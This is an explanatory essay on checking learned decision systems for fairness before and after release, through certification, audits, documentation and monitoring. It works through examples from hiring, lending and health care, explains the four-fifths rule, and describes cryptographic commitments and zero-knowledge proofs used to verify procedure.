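# Certifying learned systems before release, and auditing and monitoring them in use

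## Four ways of checking a learned system

A learned model is a decision rule whose numerical settings a computer has fitted to examples, whereas in older software a programmer wrote the rule. Employers use learned models to sort job applicants, banks use them to price loans, and welfare agencies use them to choose which claims to investigate. The people who run such a system and the people it affects may want to know whether its decisions are fair and whether anyone can explain them. There are four broad ways to find out. A certifier can examine the system before it is released to handle real cases. An auditor can examine the decisions it has produced. The developer can document how it was developed, and the organisation that uses it can monitor it as it runs.

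A chain of shops might use a software company's tool to rank applicants for cashier jobs and decide whom to interview. Charlotte Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, warns that such tools can turn away qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work. A request to read the company's algorithm would be unclear, because "algorithm" can mean several different things.

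### Program, data and weights

To build the cashier tool, engineers gather records of people whom shops hired in the past. Each record contains what the person wrote on the application form and how well they did the job, perhaps as a supervisor's rating after a year. These records are the training data, and the ratings are the labels. A training program repeatedly adjusts a list of numbers until the scores it computes from the forms come close to the ratings. The final numbers are the weights. A short scoring program then combines the weights with the entries on each new application to produce a score.

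The law-and-economics paper *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) divides "the algorithm" into a "screener" and a "trainer". The screener takes in an applicant's characteristics and returns a prediction. The trainer produces the screener, and reflects human choices about which past cases to use, which outcome to predict and which facts about applicants to consider. The paper argues that the screener follows mechanically from these choices, in response to the common worry that a learned system could be doing anything. That is true, but it helps only someone who can see the choices and the data.

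A code review covers the training program and the scoring program. The reviewer can find bugs, and can see whether the program reads a field marked "sex" and which label it tries to match. But the code doesn't contain the ranking rule, because no programmer wrote one. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt illustrates the difference between written and learned rules with two chess programs. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged positions by more than 8,000 features, and its makers chose and weighted most of them by hand. Giraffe, from 2015, worked out its own features by playing against itself for 72 hours. Tutt's other example is a spam filter that learns to treat the word "via6a" as a sign of junk mail, although nobody programmed it to. A search of the filter's source code for that word would find nothing, because the filter learned the connection from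 data and stores it in its weights.

The same program can therefore produce a fair tool or an unfair one. If the company runs it on another chain's records, it produces different weights and a different ranking.

If the reviewer is given the weights as well, a patient person could work out how much each entry on the form counts when there are a dozen weights, but not when there are millions. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) notes that even experts may be unable to predict a program's behaviour from its source code, and that with learned models they also struggle to say what any single feature contributes. The reviewer is left to feed the system applications and see what comes out, which is possible only if somebody has kept a copy. Systems for search and online advertising are trained continuously, and *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* points out that companies may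 not store enough to reconstruct the system as it stood at a given moment.

### What, when, by whom and with what access

Four questions separate the kinds of check from one another.

| Check | Object | Time | Examiner | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | The system, against a stated requirement | Before release | A body that answers for the result | Whatever that body can demand: program, weights, data, test results |
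| Audit | Mainly decisions in use, against a stated standard | One point in time | Preferably an outsider with no stake | Often only inputs and outputs |
| Documentation | Data, model and intended use, through a fixed set of questions | During development and at release | The developer writes; buyers, regulators and researchers read | Full for the writer; readers get what the writer put down |
| Monitoring | Inputs, decisions and outcomes, with rules for when to act | Repeatedly, for as long as the system is in use | Usually the organisation that uses it | Running records, plus outcomes once they arrive |

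To certify the cashier tool, a certifier would sign a statement about it before any shop used it. The statement might be that the ranking ignores age, or that men and women in a given set of test applications get high scores at nearly the same rate. It would cover only the version and cases that the certifier tested. If different sorts of people apply later (distribution shift), the test results may no longer hold.

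An audit can be done with far less access. New York City requires one for automated hiring tools, and under the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor can work from counts of how many people in each category applied and how many the tool moved forward. This is less than black-box access, which usually means seeing a system's inputs and outputs but not its weights, program or training data. The rule bars anyone from auditing a tool if they helped to develop, distribute or use it, work for the vendor or the employer, or have a financial interest in either. An employer must stop using a tool once its latest audit is more than a year old.

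The same rule shows that the categories can overlap. An employer who has never used the tool may rely on an audit of other employers' records, or on an audit that uses test data if there are too few real records for a statistically significant one. An audit on test data before first use is much like a certification test, except that the tool does not have to pass.

Documentation differs from the other checks in that developers write it about their own work, so its value depends largely on their candour and on who reads it. The shops do most of the monitoring. The chain might count how many men and women get interviews each month, and decide in advance how large a change would lead it to suspend the tool.

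What each party can check depends on what it has access to. The software company, as the provider, has the program, the weights and the training data but may never learn who applied to the shops. The chain, as the deployer, has the applicants but usually cannot see inside the system. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) consider models released for many uses, where this problem is worse. They argue that researchers still understand little about how development decisions affect fairness in use. They recommend that providers invest in studying that link and that deployers run evaluations close to the people concerned. They do not prescribe a particular fairness outcome, because the right one depends on a context that the provider of a general-purpose model does not have. A tool for hiring cashiers has a known context,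 so it makes sense to ask for fairness figures in that case.

### Measuring fairness from a table of counts

Suppose 1,000 people apply, the tool gives each a high or low score, and the chain interviews everyone with a high score. Suppose also that we know which of the 1,000 would have made good cashiers, although no employer could know this.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, would do well | 180 | 72 |
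| High score, would not | 120 | 48 |
| Low score, would do well | 60 | 56 |
| Low score, would not | 240 | 224 |
| All applicants | 600 | 400 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives a given outcome, here an interview. For group A it is 300 out of 600, or 50%, and for group B it is 120 out of 400, or 30%. The disparate impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the reference group, usually the group with the highest rate. Here it is 30% divided by 50%, or 0.6.

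The false positive rate is the share of people without the relevant quality whom the tool selects anyway. In group A, 120 of the 360 applicants who would not do well get a high score (33%), compared with 48 of 272 in group B (18%). A false positive helps a job applicant, but in a system that flags welfare claims as fraudulent, it puts an honest claimant under investigation. Job applicants are harmed by false negatives, where good candidates get low scores. This happens to 60 of the 240 good candidates in group A (25%) and 56 of the 128 in group B (44%).

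Calibration means that people with the same score have the same risk, or here the same chance of doing well, in every group. The tool passes this test, because 60% of those with a high score would do well in both group A (180 of 300) and group B (72 of 120), as would 20% of those with a low score in each group.

So the tool is calibrated, yet its error rates differ and one group gets interviews at little more than half the other's rate. This can happen without a bug. In the table, 40% of group A and 32% of group B would do well, and a difference like that generally makes the measures conflict. If the chain wanted equal selection rates, it could interview another 80 people from group B's low scorers. About 16 of them would do well, so 88 of the 200 people selected from group B would be good candidates, or 44%, against 60% in group A. Being selected would then indicate a different chance of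 doing well in each group. Which measure should govern depends on the purpose of the decision and the law that applies to it, and cannot be determined from the counts.

US employment law has relied on selection rates, which have the practical advantage that they can be calculated without knowing how the 580 rejected applicants would have performed. The four-fifths rule comes from 1978 guidelines, which appear in the federal regulations as the EEOC's *Information on impact* (2010). If a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies will generally regard that as evidence of adverse impact. The cashier tool's ratio is 0.6, well below that threshold. However, the guidelines treat the rule as a rough screen. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small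 numbers.

A worked example in the New York City rule shows how much one selection can change the ratio for a small group. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.979, and the lowest ratio for any racial or ethnic group is 0.84. When sex and ethnicity are combined, Native American or Alaska Native women are the only group below 0.8, at 0.789. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in this group, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group this small (under 2% of the data) but must justify the omission and still report the group's numbers. For tools that only give scores, the rule replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants.

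According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency planned to rescind the federal guidelines, with a final rule projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The statute behind them would remain, so a plaintiff could still show that a selection procedure causes a disparate impact, and the employer would then have to prove that the procedure is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. New York's auditors would also keep computing the ratio, under a rule that sets no level at which a tool fails.

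### Three senses of transparency

People who demand a "transparent" hiring tool may want the company to publish its code, to use a decision rule that people can understand, or to tell applicants why they were rejected.

Publishing the code gives outsiders the training and scoring programs. This can be useful for the same reasons a code review is, but it doesn't make the ranking rule any easier to understand. An understandable rule might be a points card that gives two points for each year of working at a till and one for being free at weekends, so that applicants can add up their own scores. The company could publish the card and still keep all its code secret.

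A company can give reasons for a single decision even when nobody understands the model as a whole. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) treats this as a separate problem and proposes a method called LORE. Applied to the cashier tool, LORE would invent applicants similar to the rejected one, record how the tool scores them, and fit a few simple rules to the results. The rejected applicant might then learn that an eight-month gap between jobs made the difference. Such a rule approximates the tool's behaviour only around one case, so every applicant in group B could get a sensible explanation while the disparate impact ratio stayed at 0.6.

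A company can also disclose some information about a system without publishing everything. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) proposes tailoring disclosure separately for a system's general characteristics, data, code and model. A high-level description may be enough for low-risk uses, and a company that cannot release its data can still report where they came from and how representative they are.

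### Approval in advance

The idea that an authority should approve a system before anyone relies on it is older than machine learning. Makers of safety-critical software, such as the code that flies an airliner, write down each requirement, identify the code that meets it and test that code, and a regulator checks these steps. For a learned ranking, the second step is impossible because no particular lines of code meet the requirement "rank good cashiers higher".

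Drug approval looked like a better model because it does not depend on understanding the mechanism. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* recounts how deaths from an untested medicine led the US Congress, a year later, to let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review drugs before sale. Tutt applied the model to algorithms. He argued that many drugs work in ways nobody precisely understands, and that the same would soon be true of the most important algorithms. He thought criminal law and lawsuits for damages were inadequate for regulating them, and proposed a federal agency that would set standards, require disclosure, and classify algorithms by design, complexity and potential for harm. It would also keep certain complex and dangerous algorithms off the market until they were shown to be safe and effective for their intended use, with satisfactory measures against misuse.

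A hiring tool may not have needed approval under this scheme. In a shorter statement of the idea, Tutt (2016) reserves trials before sale for especially complex algorithms that may put health and safety at significant risk, and gives self-driving cars as the example. Most of the failures he describes are ones an onlooker could spot, such as IBM's quiz-playing system Watson answering "Toronto" in a category about US cities. An onlooker could not spot a skewed selection rate from any single application.

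Later supporters cared at least as much about who must produce the evidence. Speakers in Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?* wanted the burden of proof on the developer, and saw approval as a way to narrow the gap in knowledge between developers and regulators. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) similarly argues from history that drug companies researched how their products worked because they could not sell them otherwise, and that a regulator has the most power over a company before the product reaches the market. The institute does not endorse a new agency. It finds that the drug model suits specific applications best, and is a poor fit for general-purpose base models, whose possible harms nobody can list in advance. It also quotes opponents such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who expect licensing to bring technological stagnation.

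A cashier tool is one of the easier cases by the institute's reasoning, since it has one use and the approver can ask whether it works. But someone has to define "works". *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* lists several things that might make a good cashier: having a till that balances, turning up on time, having customers who come back or selling the most. The provider has already chosen a definition by the time the tool reaches an approver, because it had to choose a label for the training data.

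## Why training data decides how fair and how readable a model is

The effect of training data is easiest to see in a program short enough to read in full. Suppose a lender's program does only two things: it works out what share of past loans people in each postcode repaid, and it approves every applicant from a postcode where that share is at least 80%.

The lender has records for two postcodes, North and South. Borrowers repaid 85% of loans in North and 82% in South, so the program approves applicants from both. Suppose the lender had instead bought its South records from another company, which had made 100 loans there with high interest and short deadlines. Borrowers repaid 70 of them, so the program computes a repayment rate of 70% and refuses everyone in South, including people who would have repaid a loan on ordinary terms.

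Each postcode has 1,000 applicants. Members of group X make up 20% of them in North and 80% in South.

| | Group X | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in North | 200 | 800 |
| Applicants in South | 800 | 200 |
| Approved, using the lender's own records | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Approved, using the bought records for South | 200 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |

The disparate impact ratio is 1.0 with the lender's own records and 0.25 with the bought ones (20% divided by 80%). The code is the same in both cases. It applies one threshold to everybody and never uses anyone's group, so a reviewer who had only the code could not tell which ratio the lender would get.

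In this example, the unfairness came from the terms of some old loans. Data can also lead to unfair decisions in other ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### What the label measures

A model predicts whatever its label measures. The best-documented case of a misleading label comes from US health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial tool that picks patients for "care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers had the tool's scores, inputs and label, along with the patients' later medical records, a combination that outsiders rarely get.

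The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone with a score above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia at the same scores. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

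The tool did not use race. Its label was each patient's total medical cost in the following year, and care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers point to obstacles to getting care, such as transport and time off work, and to lower trust and worse treatment once a patient reaches a doctor. The tool was close to calibrated for cost. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. The tool would therefore have passed an audit that tested calibration against cost but failed one that tested it against illness.

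Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the same patients, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model scored highest.

| Label | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
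| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three labels are defensible, and all three models predict reasonably well. A developer who compared the models on accuracy would have had little warning that the choice of label nearly doubled the Black share of the group.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers kept the sample, inputs and training process but used a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the label was responsible. The count of chronic conditions may still understate how ill Black patients were, because people get a diagnosis by seeing a doctor, and Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year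 against 4.94).

Human review did not make up for the label. Doctors made the final decision on enrolment, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking the patients at each score whom the chronic-conditions model predicted to be sickest would have given 26.9%.

### Too few examples

A group can also do badly because the data contain few of its members, even if every record is accurate. Suppose the true repayment rate in South, on ordinary terms, is 82%. With 10,000 records, the lender will almost certainly compute a rate above 80%. With 100, the computed rate will fall below 80% by chance about one time in four, and the program will then refuse every applicant from the postcode.

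More complicated models may also never learn what a rare group looks like. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained the same neural network repeatedly on chest X-rays from a public collection of 112,120 images labelled for 14 diseases. Women supplied 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images, depending on the run. The researchers kept the number of images constant and gave men and women the same number of cases of each disease, so neither factor could explain a difference in results. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data and tested every model on men and women separately. They measured the chance that a model scores a random X-ray with a given disease above a random one without it.

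Models trained only on X-rays from one sex did worse on the other. Even when women made up 25% of the training set, average results for women were significantly worse than with a balanced set. Models trained on the balanced set did about as well on each sex as models trained only on that sex, so including more women caused no detectable drop in results for men. The pattern held for two other network designs and a second X-ray collection.

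Larrazabal and colleagues attribute it to differences in anatomy that show up in the images. They also note that the FDA's guidance for bringing such systems to market did not explicitly list sex among the variables that should describe the sampled patients. Fields other than diagnosis are also affected. The *Gender Shades* audit of commercial face-analysis software found the highest error rates among darker-skinned women.

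### Who got into the records

A lender learns about repayment only from people it lent money to, and an employer gets performance ratings only for people it hired. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) uses a standard economic model of discrimination to show that when prejudiced staff made those choices, an algorithm trained on the results can favor the group they were prejudiced against.

A loan officer who dislikes group X might lend to its members only if they make an excellent impression in an interview, but lend to anyone else who makes a decent one. He doesn't write his impressions down. The members of X who get loans are unusually reliable, and perhaps 95% of them repay, compared with 85% of other borrowers. A model trained on these loans will rate new applicants from X too highly if it can tell the groups apart, and the more prejudiced the officer was, the more it will favour them.

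The paper calls this bias reversal. It requires that outcomes exist only for the people the officer selected, that his discrimination come from dislike rather than a belief about who repays, and that he used information the model lacks. The result comes from a simplified setting and doesn't show how often reversal happens in practice. But it means an auditor can't infer the direction of a model's bias just from knowing that the people who produced the data were biased.

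If the label were instead the officer's own decision, a model trained to predict whom he approved would copy his prejudice. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (de Laat, 2017) gives the example of a university that trains a model on past applicants whom staff prejudiced against women had marked "fit" or "unfit". South's borrowers also had a different history, because the other company did lend to them, but on terms that made repayment harder. A spreadsheet of loans and repayments could look much the same in all these cases, so somebody has to know how the lender obtained it.

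### Proxies

Neither the health tool nor the lender's program used the protected attribute, but leaving it out did not help because other recorded facts can stand in for it. *Patterns and Antipatterns, Principles, and Pitfalls* (Matthews, 2019) lists postcodes as a proxy for race, magazine subscriptions as a proxy for race or gender, and a mention of softball or polo on a CV as a clue to gender, race and class. Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that had marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

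A developer could also delete the proxies, but de Laat points out that each deletion removes information that helps the model predict. Matthews cites a warning from the computer scientist Rich Caruana that deleting the protected attribute itself can make bias harder to notice and correct. Caruana suggests keeping the attribute during training and then removing whatever the model learned from it.

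How well a proxy works depends on who the applicants are. If group X made up half the applicants in both postcodes, refusing everyone in South would leave 500 approvals in each group and a ratio of 1.0. The refusals would be just as unreasonable for people living there, but postcode would no longer be a proxy for the group. Nobody could tell whether postcode was a proxy from the code or the loan records without also knowing which groups live in each postcode.

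### Chance in the training run

The same code and data set can produce models that differ in fairness, because training a neural network usually starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices.

In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) tested which random choices in training affect fairness. They trained three sets of 50 small networks to predict from US census survey data whether a person had a high income. They varied both the starting weights and the order of the training data in the first set, only the weights in the second, and only the order in the third. They measured unfairness as the average of two gaps between men and women, in true positive rates and in false positive rates. Unfairness varied widely whenever the data order varied, and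 far less when only the starting weights did. Overall performance varied much less than unfairness in all three sets.

The networks' predictions were least stable for high-income women, the group with the fewest examples. The share of these women whose predictions changed during training was almost twice as large as in any other group.

Ganesh and colleagues also showed that a developer can exploit this. They trained finished networks for one more pass, ordering the examples so that the last batches contained a chosen mix of high-earning and lower-earning women. An even mix made the networks about as fair as established bias-reduction methods did. A mix of one to three made them less fair, even when the researchers also used those methods, and overall accuracy hardly changed. A dishonest developer could therefore make a model less fair without changing any records. A developer who only wanted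 to pass a test could keep changing the seed until a model passed.

Larger models show a similar effect. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a two-billion-parameter language model to transcribe speech, using six random seeds. On recordings similar to the training data, the six versions had word error rates within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On a public collection of volunteers' recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points. In a separate set of recordings labelled by ethnicity, Black speakers had the highest error rates, and their error rate varied by 4.68 points across seeds. The usual margin of error for a single version was only 1.76 points wide, because it accounts for the choice of test recordings but not for random variation in training.

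Ginjala and colleagues compared the effect of the seed with that of a deliberate design choice, how heavily the system compresses audio before passing it to the language model. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression for 8.3%. For age and gender, compression accounted for about 90%. When they roughly doubled the training data and made it more varied, the seed mattered less on most measures. These results come from six seeds and one family of models, so the percentages are rough.

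In one sense these experiments count against the idea that data decide fairness, since the data set never changed. But in the income experiment chance had the most influence where examples were scarce, and in the speech experiment it had less influence once the training data were larger and more varied. A code review would miss the effect of chance, because the code contains only an instruction to shuffle.

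### Why some models are longer than others

Training data affect both how fair and how readable a model is. Even with a type of model that people can read, the length of the rule it learns depends on the data.

A decision tree, for example, is a chart of questions that ends in a decision. De Laat describes how a program builds one by picking, at each step, the question that best separates the outcomes, here repaid loans and defaults. The program measures how mixed a set of loans is by its entropy, which is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), where p is the share of loans that were repaid. The entropy is 1 for an even mix and 0 when all the loans had the same outcome. The program keeps splitting the loans until every subset has an entropy of 0.

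Suppose five of ten borrowers repaid their loans. If those five all had steady jobs and the five who defaulted did not, asking about steady jobs lowers the entropy from 1 to 0, and the tree is finished after one question. If instead four of the five borrowers with steady jobs repaid, and one of the five without, the same question leaves an entropy of 0.72 on each side, so the program adds questions about age, income or postcode until it has separated out the odd cases. With thousands of untidy loans, the tree could run to hundreds of questions, and nobody is going to read it. Because the tree-building program is the same in each case, the difference in readability comes from the records.

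Developers can prune a tree or limit its size, partly because a tree that fits every odd case tends to do badly on new ones. They can also choose a method that keeps rules short, such as the rule lists of the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her co-workers, where the user sets the preferred number of rules in advance. The city of Amsterdam chose a readable model for Smart Check, its system for selecting welfare applications to investigate. How much accuracy a short rule loses depends on the data. The one-question tree makes no mistakes on the tidy loans but gets two out of ten wrong on the untidy ones.

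Many developers prefer accuracy to readability. Some methods train a decision tree 25 to 50 times, giving more weight each time to the cases it got wrong, and add up the results. Others train several hundred trees on different samples of the data and let them vote. The combined model is hard to interpret, even though anyone can follow a single tree. Neural networks are harder still. De Laat adds that developers increasingly update models as new data arrive, so an explanation that was right last month may be out of date.

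### Is opacity unavoidable?

de Laat concludes that many accurate models are inherently opaque, to experts as well as to the public. Publishing one lets people check how accurate it is but gives them no reasons for its decisions. He would have developers put interpretability first, even at some cost in accuracy.

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, denies that any system is wholly inscrutable. He accepts that the workings of learned models are generally hard to understand, but thinks critics are wrong to focus on them. People can understand a system by asking what its designers wanted it to do, what they assumed and how they tested it, and by comparing its inputs with its outputs and their consequences. They can also demand to see why whoever released the system thought it fit for its purpose, and Kroll would call releasing it without such a reason malpractice. His example is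 a credit model that learns to favour well-dressed borrowers. Good clothes may correlate with higher incomes, but they don't make anyone creditworthy, and a proper review would reject the model for that reason without tracing its calculations.

Kroll also doubts that explaining individual decisions would help much, because such explanations can be just-so stories.

The health tool gives some support to both positions. Anyone who asked what the tool predicted would have learned that it was cost, and could have started to worry without looking at the model's weights. This supports Kroll, since the obstacle was access, not complexity. But knowing the design would not have told them how large the gap was. To measure it, the researchers needed medical records linked to the scores. The design would also have told a patient little about why she in particular had missed out, which is the problem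 that concerns de Laat. The two disagree less than they seem to, because de Laat's own remedy is for developers to choose a different kind of model. He therefore also treats opacity as a choice, though avoiding it reduces accuracy.

### Hooker's objection

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* that design choices in the code, and not only the data, can create bias or make it worse. *Bias in the Machine?* summarises her argument that correcting the data requires developers to know in advance which attributes matter and to have complete and reliable labels for them, which they seldom do. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper on where bias is located, similarly finds that bias can enter through the data, the design of the algorithm and the building of the model.

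The lender's program shows that she has a point. If the lender's own records stay the same, with repayment rates of 85% and 82%, but the threshold in the code rises from 80% to 84%, the program refuses everyone in South. The ratio is then 0.25 again, although the same data gave 1.0 under the old threshold. However, a reviewer who saw the 84% threshold still could not predict the outcome without the records, because the change would have made no difference if people in South had repaid 86% of their loans.

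Two of Hooker's examples work similarly. One is the length of training, which matters because a model tends to learn common patterns before rare ones. The other is differential privacy, which protects individuals by adding random noise during training. Noise equivalent to ten repayments would change the repayment rate by ten percentage points in a postcode with 100 loans, but by a tenth of a point in one with 10,000. The developer chooses how much noise to add, but how much it harms a group depends on how many records the group has.

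A model can also exaggerate a pattern in its data. Matthews reports an experiment with photographs in which cooking was 33% more likely to involve women than men. In the predictions of a model trained on these photographs, the disparity was 68%. The increase came from the way the model learned from them.

Compressing the model is another disputed choice. Developers shrink models to make them cheaper to run, by removing weights or storing them less precisely, and earlier studies had found that removing weights can create or worsen disparate impact. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, separated the effect of compression from that of the arithmetic used to run a model. Changing only how the computer multiplied and added, and not the stored weights, changed the decisions for some people near the threshold but none of the fairness verdicts the researchers had planned to test.

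Running a model with 24 billion parameters in a compressed 8-bit format had a larger effect. In a task that asked it to classify people as employed or not, it selected 54% of them instead of 45%. The gap in selection rates between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, below the fairness test's limit of 5. When Zhang and Chu had the compressed version select the same number of people as the original, it failed the test again, so they do not conclude that compression made the model fairer. No configuration changed a verdict under the four-fifths rule, and every verdict that did change was close enough to the limit that sampling error could have caused the change. In these experiments, compression could decide a borderline case, but it did not produce a gap close to the size of the one that came from the choice of label in the health tool.

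The label is hard to place on either side of the argument because it is part of the data, but a developer selects it, often in a single line of code. Obermeyer and colleagues describe their remedy as a change to the data, while Hooker could fairly call it a change to the objective. A code reviewer could find the line that selects cost as the label, but would need patient records to know how that choice affected Black patients.

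The choice of input variables also affects fairness, and was central to a dispute over the US lender Upstart. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, was worried about the model's use of education data, such as the name of an applicant's college. In 2020 the NAACP and Upstart agreed to an investigation by the law firm Relman Colfax, which found a legally relevant difference in approval rates between Black and white applicants. The investigators then built models with different combinations of variables and measured the disparate impact of each. One was less discriminatory but predicted somewhat less well, and the law was unclear on how much worse an alternative could be and still count as equivalent. The search took so long that Upstart updated its model before the investigators had finished.

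## What can be certified before release

Upstart replaced its model while the investigators were still studying it. Certification avoids that problem because it happens before release. What a certificate can cover depends on what the certifier examines. For the cashier tool, the certifier could examine the code, the procedure for applying it, the trained model or the whole training run.

### Code

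Kroll, Huey and colleagues describe in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) how computer scientists check a program. An analyst who reads the code can learn what data the program takes in, what kind of output it produces and where it treats some inputs differently from others. But people reading code also miss errors. Heartbleed, a security flaw that threatened most internet users, came from a common programming error that went unnoticed for two years in code anyone could read.

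Running the program on test cases reveals more, but no computer could try every possible set of answers to a form with 100 yes-or-no questions. Reading the code and testing the program work better together, because one test can stand for a whole class of inputs if the code shows that the program treats them alike.

A mathematical proof can establish an invariant, which is a fact about a program that holds for every input. Engineers state the invariant and derive it from the code by logic. Aircraft makers use such proofs for flight software, and researchers have verified entire operating systems. For the cashier tool, a certifier could prove that the scoring program never reads the field marked "sex".

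Rice's theorem (1953) limits how far certification can be automated. If some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no method can decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would ever reject a woman. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P and then rejects every woman who applies. The new program would reject women if and only if P finishes, so the checker could also tell whether P finishes. Alan Turing had already proved that no method can do that for every program, so no such checker can exist.

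Despite the theorem, people can still prove things about a particular program, especially one written with proof in mind. For the cashier tool, the main obstacle is that the ranking rule is in the weights rather than the code, so any proof from the code alone holds equally for fair and unfair weights. The theorem matters less here because the scoring program does a fixed number of multiplications and additions and always finishes.

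A proof also covers only the written requirement. Kroll and colleagues warn that a program can be verified to match its specification even if that specification is incomplete, unlawful or bad policy. For example, a program verified never to read the field marked "sex" could still give a lower score to the captain of a women's chess club.

### Procedure

Even if an organisation publishes its whole model, a rejected applicant may wonder whether the organisation used it to decide her case. Kroll and colleagues call the assurance she lacks procedural regularity, which has four parts. The organisation applies the same rule to everyone, and it fixes the rule before knowing who the applicants are. Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision, and no interested party controls any random numbers the rule uses. Their method lets the organisation prove all four while keeping the rule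 secret.

Before it accepts applications, the company publishes a cryptographic commitment to its scoring program and weights, perhaps in a newspaper. A commitment is a short string, typically 128 or 256 bytes, that reveals nothing about the committed data but prevents the company from later substituting different data. For each applicant, the company makes two more commitments, one to her form and one to her result.

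The company could still seal gibberish in an envelope or refuse to open it. So with each decision it also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which is cryptographic evidence that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that the program in the first envelope, run on the form in the second, gives the result in the third. Anyone can check the proof and can also see that the first envelope is the same for every applicant. If an applicant sues, a court can order the company to open the envelopes.

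Kroll and colleagues use the example of the US diversity visa lottery, which offers 50,000 immigrants a year the right to live in the country. Some entrants suspect the government of choosing the winners, and programming errors led the State Department to initially announce incorrect results for the 2012 fiscal year. Publishing the code would not resolve these doubts, because the program takes its random numbers from the operating system, so nobody can rerun it and get the same winners. Entrants also don't want their names made public.

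In the redesign, the State Department publishes commitments to its code and to the entrants' data. It then combines random numbers from several sources, such as a public draw and outside organisations, into a single seed that determines the order of the winners. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the committed code, run on the committed data, produced the announced result. The department therefore can't rerun the lottery until it likes the outcome. (Fixing the training seed in the same way would hinder a developer who keeps retraining until a model passes a fairness test.) The department could still enter invented people and give their places to anyone it chose. Kroll and colleagues say that ruling this out is harder, and point to methods from secure voting.

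They acknowledge that none of this makes the rule fair. For example, the lender that refused everyone in South could prove that it applied the same threshold to every applicant.

The method can also cover a fairness requirement if someone states it precisely enough for a second program to check. The company can then publish the checking program and prove in zero knowledge that its secret model passes. For example, it could prove that no applicant's credit score would change if the entry for gender were reversed. That requirement would miss other entries that act as proxies for gender, since the test leaves them unchanged. Kroll and colleagues don't believe any fixed rule can guarantee compliance with discrimination law, and they want people to keep reviewing fairness after decisions are made.

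### The trained model

A certifier with access to the trained model can measure properties that cannot be determined from the code alone. *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (Segal, Adi and colleagues, 2020) presents a test that lets a regulator do this without seeing the weights.

The regulator holds test cases that the company has never seen, each labelled with the person's group and the right answer. The regulator and the company run a secure computation, a cryptographic method for calculating a joint result without revealing either side's input. The computation uses the model to classify every case and counts the errors in each group. The regulator learns whether the model passed and receives a hash of the model, a short fingerprint that would change if any weight changed.

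The fairness gap is the largest difference in error rates between any two groups. Suppose the regulator wants to certify that the true gap is at most ε, and accepts a probability δ of being wrong. The model passes if the measured gap is below ε and each group has at least 2/(ε − gap)² × ln(2GY/δ) test cases, where G is the number of groups and Y the number of possible answers. With two groups, two answers, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, a measured gap of 0.01 requires about 6,300 cases from each group.

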